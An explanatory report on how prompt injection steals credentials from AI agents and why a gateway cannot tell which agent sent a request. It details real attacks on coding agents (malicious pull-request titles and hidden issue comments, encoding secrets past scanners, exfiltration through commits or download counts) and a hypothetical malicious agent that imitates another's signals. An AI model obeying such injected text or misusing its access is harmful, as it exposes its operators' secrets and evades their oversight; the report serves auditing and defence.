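# Credential theft from AI agents by prompt injection, and why a gateway cannot tell which agent sent a request

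## What credentials agents hold and what a gateway checks

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and the tools it can call. Companies use agents to answer mail, write code, query databases and publish software. Almost all of these jobs involve a service that requires a credential, a piece of secret data that the service accepts as proof that a request is authorized. Agents therefore hold credentials, and they also read a lot of text written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads, intending the model to follow them. One possible instruction is to hand over a credential.

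Organisations with several agents often route the agents' requests through a gateway, a server that checks, logs and forwards them. A gateway can hold the most valuable keys so that the agents don't have to. Whether it can tell the agents apart depends on what each agent presents to it, and the usual credentials are not enough.

### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, and the program around it acts on that output. At each step, the program assembles the context, which is everything the model will see: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model replies with an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, fetch a page or query a database. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the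 model.

An agent's environment is the place where its tool calls run, such as a developer's laptop, a container or a build server. It has files, network connections and environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and by default passes on to any program it launches.

A secret can be in the model's context or in the environment where its commands run. If a developer pastes a key into the agent's instructions, the key is in the context and the model can repeat it in any output. If the key is in an environment variable, the model has not seen it, but the model can request a command that prints the variable, which puts the key into the context as ordinary tool output. An assessor who is told that the model never sees the key therefore also has to check whether anything the model can start is able to read it.

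On a developer's machine, a coding agent usually has direct access to credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for giving agents keys held in secure hardware, lists what such an agent typically inherits: an SSH key for logging in to other machines, an access token for the code host GitHub, a cloud provider's command-line profile, and a token for publishing packages. The agent also starts subprocesses that its own safeguards do not monitor. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) calls this arrangement the dominant one and objects that the agent "can both use and reveal the same bearer credential".

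### Keys and tokens

An API key is a string that a service issues to a customer and checks on every request. It normally works until someone revokes it. A personal access token does the same job for one user's account. OAuth is a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without giving it their password. The application instead obtains access tokens, which are often valid for about an hour.

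Most of these are bearer tokens. The internet standard *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", without having to "prove possession of cryptographic key material". A program sends the token in a web request header, as in `Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`, and the receiving server compares or decodes the string. Anyone who holds an API key that travels as a plain string can use it in the same way, whatever its issuer calls it.

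Because anyone who holds a token can use it, Jones and Hardt require encrypted connections and tell implementers to protect tokens in storage and in transit. These precautions stop eavesdroppers but do little to prevent a client from sending its own token to the wrong place over an encrypted connection.

An agent behind a gateway involves two credentials. The upstream key is the credential that an outside service accepts, such as a model provider's API key. The proxy token works only at the gateway, which then uses the upstream key on the agent's behalf. A thief with the upstream key can call the provider from anywhere without appearing in the gateway's logs, but a stolen proxy token works only through the gateway, where the operator can record the requests and block them. Both credentials are normally bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, so a gateway limits the harm a thief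 can do but not who can use a stolen credential.

### How common static credentials are

Much of the available evidence concerns MCP, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a common way to connect agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, and it usually needs a credential to reach the service behind them. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), this is often a long-lived API key supplied by the user, because many of these services do not support OAuth. Most servers read the key from a command-line argument or an environment variable, which the host application often sets from a configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab worked this way.

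Skverer (2025) wrote *State of MCP Server Security 2025* for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for software accounts. The report found that about 88% of the open-source servers it covered required credentials. About 53% relied on static credentials, meaning API keys or personal access tokens that stay the same until somebody replaces them, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers that took API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

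These percentages are probably shares of roughly 3,600 servers, not the 5,205 that Ganesan and others cite. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories and had a language model classify each one from its README file, and about 30% turned out not to be real servers. The classifier also put 26.4% of servers in an "unknown" category. The unknown, static and OAuth groups add up to the 88%, so even if every unknown server used OAuth, static credentials would still lead by 53% to 35%. The finding that static keys dominate therefore holds, at least for well-starred projects in 2025 whose documentation matched their code, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

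Static keys also end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, up 34% from 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were credentials for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting such leaks, also found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. According to Ganesan, 2,117 of those (about 9%) were valid. GitGuardian (2026) attributes the secrets in these files partly to server documentation that tells users to put credentials in the configuration file.

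Most of these leaks are accidents by people and their coding tools, so the totals measure how many secrets are exposed, not how often an attacker tricks an agent into revealing one. They also show that a leaked key can stay useful for years, since 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian detected in 2022 still worked four years later.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent and types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions somewhere the agent will read them later, such as a bug report, a web page, a README file or a tool description. Indirect injection requires no account on the victim's systems, and the attacker may never interact with the agent.

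Direct and indirect prompt injection both work because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. A developer can label a passage as untrusted, and training can make a model less likely to obey it, but the label is just more text and can't enforce anything. Ganesan models the indirect attacker as a "content injector" who controls issues, documentation, tool outputs or the source code of a dependency, and can use them to steer what the model writes and which tools it calls. If the agent can read a secret and send data out, such an attacker has everything needed to steal it.

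### One request through a gateway

Suppose an agent wants to call an outside service. With a gateway in between, the request goes through six steps.

1. **Receive.** The gateway accepts the connection and reads the request: its method, destination, headers and body.
2. **Check the token.** It takes the proxy token from the header and establishes whether the token is genuine, current and unrevoked. Some tokens are references that the gateway looks up in a database; others carry signed contents that it can verify on the spot.
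3. **Apply rules.** It finds the permissions attached to the token and compares the request with them. Rules may cover the destination, the type of action, the size of the request, or the rate of calls.
4. **Add the upstream key.** It removes the proxy token and inserts the real credential.
5. **Forward.** It sends the request to the outside service and relays the reply to the agent.
6. **Log.** It records the time, an identifier for the token, the destination, the decision and the outcome.

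The gateway runs its checks before adding the key so that a request that fails them never carries the real credential. Jin and colleagues built a strict version of this sequence into CapSeal, a prototype credential broker. A credential broker holds upstream keys and either adds them to requests or issues short-lived tokens in their place. It can be part of a gateway or, as in CapSeal, a separate program on the agent's own machine. CapSeal compares the method, host and path with what it has granted, limits the size of the body, admits only listed headers and refuses any authorization header that the agent tries to supply. It also checks the body against a fixed schema, so that an agent with permission to call an address cannot send arbitrary content there. It uses the key only after the request passes these checks, and it removes credentials from the reply in case the service echoes them.

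After step 4, the outside service receives the gateway's key and none of the agent's credentials. Unless the gateway also passes on a label for the agent, the service's logs list all agents' requests under a single customer. Any record of which agent acted has to come from the gateway.

### Valid, allowed, and sent by whom

In the six steps, the gateway checks whether the token is valid and whether its permissions cover the action, but neither check establishes who sent the request.

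The error codes in *RFC 6750* cover problems with the token or the request. A server returns `invalid_token`, with status 401, when a token has expired or its issuer has revoked it. It returns `insufficient_scope`, with status 403, when the token is valid but carries too few permissions. A third code covers malformed requests. No code covers a valid token sent by the wrong party, and there could hardly be one, because by definition anyone who holds a bearer token is equally entitled to use it.

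Attribution means establishing which agent sent a request, which is separate from whether the request was allowed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the agent as configured, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated to it. Two agents can run on the same model, and one agent's configuration can run as a thousand processes at once. For an operator with a handful of agents behind a gateway, the practical question is which configured agent sent a request.

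### Eight agents and one token

Suppose a software company runs eight agents behind one gateway. The gateway holds the upstream keys for a model provider, a code host and a public package registry. The operator created one proxy token and put it in the environment of all eight agents as a shared token.

One agent, the issue reader, sorts bug reports that anyone on the internet can file. Another, the release publisher, uploads new versions of the company's software to the registry. A third, the summariser, condenses long documents for the staff. It comes from an outside supplier, and the company does not know that its maker designed it to misuse whatever access it gets. The other five do internal chores and behave well, but they hold the same token.

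The gateway attaches its rules to the token. The token must permit publishing because the release publisher needs to publish, so every agent that holds the token can publish.

When a request to publish a new version arrives with a valid token whose permissions cover the action, the gateway adds the registry key, forwards the request and logs the token's identifier. The release publisher may have sent the request as part of its ordinary work. The issue reader may have sent it after reading instructions planted in a bug report. The summariser may have sent it because its maker built it to. If the gateway relies on the token alone, its log entry is the same in all three cases.

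### How many organisations share credentials

The example is plausible, though survey estimates of how typical it is vary. The largest 2026 survey, by the API tool maker Postman, covered nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 30% of them had agents use ordinary API credentials rather than a separate login, and about four in ten had not decided how agent credentials should work. *69% Of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents With Shared Credentials* (2026) reports that 69% of enterprises in a VentureBeat survey had agents sharing credentials. That survey covered only 107 enterprises, according to AInauten's *The agent security gap*.

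Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for the share of organisations that run agents on shared API keys. The figure appears to come from a survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells agent-management software, and may cover only how agents authenticate to one another. By contrast, SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 3% of organisations acknowledge shared or inherited credentials. Another 32.2% in the same survey required individual identities but did not consistently enforce the rule, so some of their agents presumably share credentials too.

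Much of the spread arises because the surveys asked about different things, such as an agent borrowing a script's key, eight agents sharing one token, and policy rather than practice. They agree more closely on how many organisations give each agent its own identity: about a third for Postman, 32% for VentureBeat, and 21.9% in the figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite for treating agents as independent identities. SecureWorld's 54.5% is the outlier. An assessor who knows nothing else about an organisation can more safely assume that its agents do not have separate identities.

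Good organisation elsewhere in a company is weak evidence that its agents don't share credentials. Pogorelec notes that in Postman's data, companies that said they design their APIs first were more likely to keep an inventory of agents and to give each agent its own identity. These companies also ran more agents, and 43.2% of the companies let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that did not design APIs first at all.

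## How to trace the ways an injected instruction gets a secret out

If several agents share a token, an attacker needs to trick only one of them to get it. In the company with eight agents, the issue reader is the natural place to start, because it reads text from strangers. An assessor should still audit every agent separately, since agents that share a token may read different text, have different tools and run on machines with different secrets.

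To steal a secret by injection, an attacker needs text that reaches the agent, a secret within the agent's reach, a way to read that secret, and a channel that carries it somewhere the attacker can look. The audit covers these in order.

### A four-step audit

1. List the untrusted text that reaches the agent. This means anything that someone outside the organisation can write or change, such as bug reports, web pages, emails, the titles of proposed code changes, tool descriptions and the results of searches. Include configuration files in any folder the agent opens, because the program around the model may act on them before the model has read a word.

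2. List the secrets that the agent's process can read, whether or not its job requires them. The assessor should do this from inside the agent's own environment and under the same user account. Documentation usually covers only the secrets that somebody meant to provide.

3. For each secret, find the tools that can read it. A general command line can normally read whatever its user account can read. A narrower tool may have no access to files but hold a key of its own, which it could print in an error message.

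4. List the permitted channels that carry data out. Replies, comments, code commits, emails and public logs all count, and so do web requests, since an agent can put data in the address of a page it asks for. A gateway's list of allowed destinations is a good starting point, but for each one the assessor also has to ask who can read what arrives there.

Suppose the issue reader can run commands and posts its answers publicly under each bug report. A stranger can file a bug report that tells it to print the environment variable holding the proxy token and include the token in its answer. Blocking any one of these steps closes this path. The issue reader's job is to read bug reports and answer them, so the company has to take away the command line or the token. Keeping secrets out of an agent's reach is usually the more reliable fix, and a later section explains how to do it. In a variant of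 step 4, the agent sends data to an approved service under the attacker's own key. The discussion of limits on identified agents covers that variant.

A list made by reading configuration files is likely to have gaps, so it is worth testing. The assessor can put a fake key with a unique marker in each place that might hold a secret, run the agent on ordinary work and on text with a harmless planted instruction, then search everything the agent produced for the markers. The search should include encoded versions of each marker.

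### Where secrets sit

| Place | How a secret gets there | How an injected instruction can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A developer puts a key in the agent's instructions, or a user pastes one into the chat | The model can repeat it without using any tool |
| Environment variables | The operator sets them when the agent starts, and programs it launches inherit them | Any command that prints the environment |
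| Other processes on the machine | The agent's parent program or an MCP server holds keys of its own | A command that inspects running processes |
| Files | Cloud profiles, login keys, command history and temporary files | Any tool that reads files |
| Tool configuration | Users write keys into MCP configuration files or command-line arguments | A tool that reads files, or a list of running processes and their arguments |
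| Logged output | A tool prints a key while it works | The key is already in the model's context |

Other processes and logged output are easy to miss. After a developer removes a key from the prompt and the shell environment, the agent may still be able to get it from another process that holds it or from the output of a script that prints it.

### Comment and Control

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes complete paths of this kind in three widely used coding agents. All three work on GitHub, where users report bugs by filing issues and propose code changes by opening pull requests. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start a script on a temporary machine whenever someone does either. A project's maintainers can have the script run an agent, and they give it the keys it needs. Guan found the pattern in Anthropic's agent first, then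 tested others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

| Agent | Attacker's text | Secrets exposed | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key, GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, or the job's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini API key | Public comment on the issue |
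| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Three GitHub tokens and a single-use value for the job | File in a pull request |

Anthropic's action copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt. It then started Claude without restricting its tools, and the new process inherited every environment variable. The researchers wrote a title that broke out of its place in the prompt and continued with instructions to inspect the running processes. Claude did so and included the results in its review. The action posted the review as a comment, where the stolen keys appeared as a security finding. The keys also appeared in the job's log, and Guan considers the log the stealthier route because maintainers rarely read it.

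For Google's agent, the researchers combined an injected issue title with increasingly forceful comments until the agent publicly posted its own API key. In both cases, GitHub carried the instructions and the stolen data, so the attacker did not need a server. Filing the issue or opening the pull request started the agent without any action by a maintainer.

Not every project with such an agent is exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from outsiders' copies of a project, though some maintainers turn this protection off. The protection does not cover issues, however, which is where the attacks on Gemini and Copilot began. For each event that starts an agent, an assessor should therefore check who can cause it and which secrets the job receives.

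### Why GitHub's extra protections failed

In a single attack, Guan got past all three protections GitHub had added to Copilot beyond the model's training and instructions: a filter on environment variables, a scanner for secrets and a network firewall.

The attacker files a GitHub issue that contains a harmless request and, inside an HTML comment, a second set of instructions. GitHub's normal page view hides the comment, but the model receives the raw text. A maintainer sees the harmless request and assigns the issue to Copilot. This is the only one of the three attacks that requires a victim to act.

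The environment filter removed sensitive variables from the shell where Copilot runs commands, but not from the parent program or the MCP server running beside it. On that machine, a command in the shell could read the environments of other processes, and the four credentials came from the MCP server's environment.

Before Copilot uploads a change, it sends the change to GitHub's secret scanner, which looks for patterns such as the fixed prefixes of GitHub tokens. Following the injected instructions, Copilot encoded the data before this scan. The encoded text no longer contained the prefixes, so the scanner found nothing. Anyone can reverse a standard encoding without a key.

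The firewall allowed connections only to listed sites. GitHub has to be on the list because Copilot's job is to upload code there. Copilot committed the encoded data as a 158-kilobyte file in an ordinary pull request, and the attacker downloaded and decoded it.

A single missed process was enough to defeat the filter, so in step 2 an assessor should check the whole machine, not only the shell. Secret scanners are useful for catching accidents, because a developer who commits a key by mistake doesn't encode it first. They are weak against an injected agent, because the attacker chooses how the secret is encoded. A firewall limits where the agent can send data, which helps only if outsiders can't read what the agent writes to the permitted destinations.

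### How the vendors responded

Anthropic first rated the flaw in its action 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and later raised the score to 9.4. The score applies only to Anthropic's action, not to the other two agents. The company paid a $100 bounty and told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It also extended its security documentation and blocked the command the researchers had used to list processes. Guan pointed out that another common command gives the same information.

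Google paid $1,337. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, its fix added warnings to the model's instructions and left the agent's tools unchanged. GitHub first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with code recovered from Copilot showing that GitHub had built the filter to prevent the reported problem. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the exposure as a known architectural limitation that it was working to restrict.

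Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's action still works in principle with different wording, but had not tried to fully bypass the fix. The claim is plausible because the agent still had far more tools than a code review requires. Guan recommends allowing only the tools and secrets a job needs, since a list of forbidden commands will always miss some.

### Flaws in the program around the model

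In August 2026 the security company Novee presented further attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat conference. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that one untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow, and that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories under default settings. The CVE catalogue, the public register of software vulnerabilities, has June entries for two related flaws, both in the program around the model.

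CVE-2026-54316 affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It normally asks the user before it fetches a web page, but it had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. As GitHub's *Claude Code* (2026) explains, an attacker who got text into the agent's context could direct it to request files from the attacker's own pages there. Hugging Face counts each request as a download. If the attacker assigns a meaning to each file, the download counts can encode a message containing files, environment variables or the output of commands. A rule that permits only reading would not stop this, because the agent only downloads files.

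The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0 (medium), partly because the attacker first needs a successful injection. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. An assessor can check any list of approved sites for the same problem, because approving the hostname of a site where strangers can publish also approves the strangers' pages.

CVE-2026-12537 affected Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and the GitHub action built on it. Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives it the maximum score, 10.0. When the agent ran without a human present, as it does in GitHub Actions, it trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, so an attacker could put a malicious settings file in a pull request. The agent's sandbox is an isolated area meant to contain its commands, but the program that launches the sandbox processed the file unsafely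 and ran the attacker's code on the host machine before the sandbox started.

Even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this attack, so step 1 of the audit includes configuration files. Step 2 also has to include secrets on the host, because code that runs before the sandbox starts is not confined to it.

Google's earlier advisory, reproduced in GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026), describes a second problem. In the mode that runs tools without asking for approval, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed part of its list of allowed commands. If a maintainer had permitted one harmless command, an injected instruction could run any command. An assessor who read only the settings would have recorded the agent as tightly restricted, so Step 3 should include an attempt to run a command that the settings forbid.

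Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI, released in April. Its GitHub action uses the newest version by default, but projects that pinned an older version have to update it themselves. When the two CVE entries appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either.

### Secrets in logged output

Some leaks begin with a careless print statement. Programmers often print a script's internal values while testing it. In ordinary software those values appear on the programmer's screen or in a log file, but an agent's program adds them to the model's context with the rest of the tool's output.

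*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with scripts, that teaches an agent a new task. Many skills run directly on the user's machine with access to its environment variables and configuration files. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 (10%) of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

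The researchers first searched the text and code of the sampled skills for signs of risky credential handling, which left 3,156 skills to test. They ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake keys with unique markers, and recorded network traffic, file changes and printed output. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted instruction to reveal a key. A skill counted as suspicious if signs of a leak appeared in at least two ordinary runs or in any attack run. Three reviewers then compared the behaviour of the 1,427 suspicious skills with their documentation and cleared 907, mostly because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of what the skill did.

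The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 separate problems. The reviewers attributed the problems to carelessness in 437 of these skills and to malice in 83. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. If the rest of the marketplace is similar, about 5,200 of its skills leak credentials. This estimate doesn't measure the share of agents affected, because the sample counted a skill that nobody installs the same as a popular one.

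Printed output, mostly left over from debugging, accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems (73.5%) in carelessly written skills. That is 59% of all 1,708 problems when those in malicious skills are included.

Chen and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the affected skills were exploitable, meaning that 466 of the 520 exposed a credential while running. The other 54 had keys written into their published source code. For most of the 466, the credential reached the model's context, and a thief would still need a way to get it out. Only 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker's server. The paper describes the 466 as leaking during normal execution, but in its own tests, 237 of the 520 leaked under attack and in at most one of the three ordinary runs. That leaves at most 283 skills, 83 malicious and 200 careless, that leaked consistently on ordinary tasks.

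One carelessly written skill, google-workspace, printed an OAuth access token during normal operation, along with the refresh token used to get new access tokens when old ones expire. Both entered the model's context without an attacker's involvement. From there, they would normally be sent to the model's provider with each further request in the conversation and saved in any transcript the operator keeps. An attacker who later injected an instruction would only have to tell the model to repeat the tokens, which the researchers confirmed with an injection test.

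Secrets can also leak accidentally through files. Another skill, which packages Mac applications, wrote a developer's private signing key to a shared temporary folder where any process on the machine could read it.

An assessor who checks only a skill's code will miss most of these leaks, because 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through the combination of their written instructions and code. In some, for example, the instructions told the agent to pass a user's key to a function that forwarded it elsewhere. The fake-key test catches such cases without anyone having to work out the interaction in advance. A pattern scanner between the tool and the model is also useful against leaks through printed output, because it can remove recognisable keys before they enter the context.

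### How often injections succeed

Newer models resist injections much better than older ones, but steps 2 to 4 may still be necessary because some injections succeed. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection but 97.13% robust to indirect injection. An agent that reads text from strangers is exposed to indirect injection, which succeeded in 2.87% of the tests.

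Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety report published with the model in June 2026, gives a lower rate for coding tasks. Digital Applied (2026) quotes it as 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The tests made 200 attempts per scenario, using adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behaviour. Anthropic has since released newer models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November system card, which has a section on prompt injection.

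The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic come from different tests, so they do not show which model is safer. A low score can also result from weak attacks. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, every other known benchmark that tested the model found a failure rate of zero.

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the two reported rates, treated as rates per attempt, the formula gives:

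| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.41% | 4% | 34% | 98% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate the risk from repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older model by the security firm Gray Swan, in which one strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. From the 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

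The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose that no attempt works on 37% of the test cases and that each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate is then 4.7% for a single attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures might fit too. But if the real mixture is similar, repeated attempts are nearly certain to succeed against some setups and useless against others, and an operator can't tell from the average which kind they have.

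A reader of a system card should also check what the percentage counts. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts on one agent would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more resistant than it appears from the table.

Repeated attempts take little effort when an agent starts automatically. Anyone can file another issue, and an attacker can try the same text on thousands of projects at once, where even a success rate of 0.41% would produce about four successes per thousand attempts. Operators can reduce the number of attempts by requiring a maintainer's approval before the agent reads anything from a first-time contributor, although the Copilot attack shows that a maintainer may approve text without seeing all of it.

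## How to work out what a gateway can know about the sender

After an attacker steals an agent's token through prompt injection, the operator needs to know who has used it. An entry in the gateway's log identifies the sender only if nobody else could have sent a request that looked the same.

### When two senders look the same

A gateway's observation of a request consists of the token, the network address at the other end of the connection, the headers, the content and the time. Any rule the gateway applies, whether a permission check or a trained classifier, takes an observation and returns a decision or a guess.

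Suppose agents A and B can both produce the observation *o*. Any rule *f* has only *o* as input, so it returns *f*(*o*) for both agents. If the rule is random, each result has the same probability for both. No rule can therefore allow the request when A sends it and refuse it when B does, and no later analysis of the same data can establish which agent sent it.

A gateway can also use earlier requests, for example by flagging a token's first attempt to publish. The observation is then the whole history, and the argument applies to any sender whose requests fit that history. Such a rule catches a thief who behaves unlike the victim, but misses one who makes the victim's usual request at the usual hour.

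The argument depends on what B could send, which may be very different from what B normally sends. If two agents' requests happen to differ, the gateway can easily tell them apart until one agent has a reason to imitate the other. To tell them apart reliably, the gateway has to observe something that B can't produce, such as proof that the sender holds a private key that B doesn't have.

### The eight agents after a leak

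Suppose the issue reader leaks the eight agents' shared token by printing it in a public answer. That night, the gateway receives a request with that token to publish a new version of the company's software. The gateway forwards the request and logs it as valid.

The summariser sent the request using the token it already held, so it didn't need the leak. But an investigator who finds the token in a public answer will probably suspect a stranger or the issue reader, and the log entry doesn't rule out either. There were eight possible senders before the leak, and it added everyone who read the answer and can reach the gateway.

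The same problem makes it hard to find the person responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared credentials as one reason an organisation may identify the agent at fault but be unable to connect it to an accountable person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

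### How far a signal shifts the odds

Some differences between agents may survive in the log, and Bayes' rule gives the weight they deserve. Start with eight equally likely senders, each with a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. Suppose a certain header appears in 90% of the issue reader's requests and in 10% of each other agent's requests, and the disputed request has it. Bayes' rule multiplies each agent's starting probability by the rate at which that agent shows the signal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The equal starting probabilities cancel out:

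P(issue reader | signal) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 7 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 1.6 ≈ 56%

Even when a request carries a signal that is nine times as common in the reader's requests as in other agents' requests, there is a 44% chance that another agent sent it.

Suppose the summariser copies the header and includes it in 90% of its requests. The total rises to 2.4, and the reader and the summariser each have a probability of 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%. The header is still evidence against the six agents that don't copy it, but the odds between the reader and the summariser are 1 to 1, as they were at the start. An operator who doesn't know about the copying will still calculate 56% for the reader.

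Adding a second signal of the same strength, independent of the first, gives:

| Evidence | Issue reader | Summariser | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| One signal, no copying | 56% | 6% | 6% |
| One signal, summariser copies it | 37.5% | 37.5% | 4% |
| Two signals, no copying | 92% | 1% | 1% |
| Two signals, summariser copies both | 48% | 48% | 0.6% |

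More signals narrow the possible senders to the reader and whoever imitates it, but they can't tell the two apart. In practice, a second signal adds less information than the table suggests, because signals are rarely independent. For example, two agents running the same software tend to share headers and timing.

For a single signal that nobody copies to raise the probability that the reader sent a request to 99%, it would have to be 693 times as common in the reader's requests as in anyone else's, for example 90% against 0.13%. The starting probabilities matter too. If only the release publisher has ever published anything, an operator will reasonably suspect it first, which helps a thief who publishes something avoid suspicion.

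### Who can copy each signal

| Signal | Who can produce it |
|---|---|
| Bearer token | Anyone who has a copy |
| Network address | Any program on the same machine, or any agent behind the same shared address |
| Header in which the agent names itself | Anyone who can send a request |
| User-Agent header, which names the client software | Anyone who can send a request |
| Session or trace identifier | Anyone who has seen one |
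| Content and writing style | Anyone who replays an old request or runs the same model in the same program |
| Timing | Anyone who runs the same software or is willing to wait |

The network address is the hardest of these to fake from elsewhere. The gateway replies to the address it was given, so a sender using a false one can't complete an ordinary connection. But agents in one cluster often share an address, and code on the agent's own machine shares it too. In Ganesan's threat model, such code is a separate adversary, and one example is a compromised package's install script. If another server sits in front of the gateway, the gateway may get the original address only from a header, and the operator has to make sure callers can't write that header themselves.

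Researchers have had some success identifying agents from content. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identified the model behind a browser agent from its actions on web pages. It scored up to 96% across 14 models on F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms. A classifier trained on one harness (the program around the model) did not work on another. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) sets traps for attacking agents, such as a fake MCP server that asks the agent to write something, and infers the model version and the harness from the reply.

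Both methods identify a type of agent. If the issue reader and the summariser run the same model in the same harness, even a perfect classifier gives the same answer for both. They would be easier to tell apart if the summariser's supplier used a different model, but a request to publish a package contains little more than a name, a version number and a file, so it carries few traces of the model's style.

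Traffic patterns have similar limits. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) trained a neural network to recognise agents from their network traffic. Because web agents can falsify the User-Agent header, *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines timing with details of the encrypted connection, the web request and the agent's behaviour in a browser. These signals are harder to imitate than a header, so they are useful against a thief who hasn't tried to imitate them.

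A missing signal can be more informative than a matching one. If the disputed request lacks the header that the issue reader sends 90% of the time, the probability that the reader sent the request falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 7 × 0.9), or 1.6%. This calculation holds only if the reader is behaving normally, because an injected instruction can make an agent omit the header.

The operator may have evidence that the gateway lacks. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), when an agent attacks a service, the service can see the accounts, traffic and actions involved, while the model's vendor has the logs that identify the session. For example, when an agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately found unusual activity in the evaluation that had caused it. A company that runs both the gateway and the agents can search the agents'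 transcripts for a tool call that matches the disputed request. It can do this for the issue reader, but the summariser's supplier may hold that agent's transcripts and has a reason to alter them.

### What a widely used gateway records

In LiteLLM, a widely used gateway for model providers and tools, proxy tokens are called virtual keys. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, an administrator requests a new key from the gateway and can attach an owner, a team, an expiry date, a list of permitted models and a budget. The documentation suggests team ownership for keys that several people share, as in a production application. An operator can give each agent its own key or put one key in all eight environments, and the gateway accepts either.

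LiteLLM's *Spend Tracking* shows the row that the gateway writes for each model request. Some fields come from the gateway's record of the key and others from the request itself:

| Field in the log | Where the value comes from | What another holder of the key can do |
|---|---|---|
| `api_key` | Hash of the key that the sender presented | Produces the same hash |
| `user` and `team_id` | Owner and team stored with the key | Produces the same values |
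| `request_tags` | Labels in the request, with the User-Agent added by default | Can write any labels |
| `end_user` | The `user` value in the request | Can write any name |

The log's two name fields are easy to confuse because a `user` value sent in the request is logged as `end_user`, while the log's `user` field holds the key's owner. LiteLLM warns that callers can use the value they send to have their spending counted under a made-up name. It advises operators who hand out keys to set the owner when they create each key.

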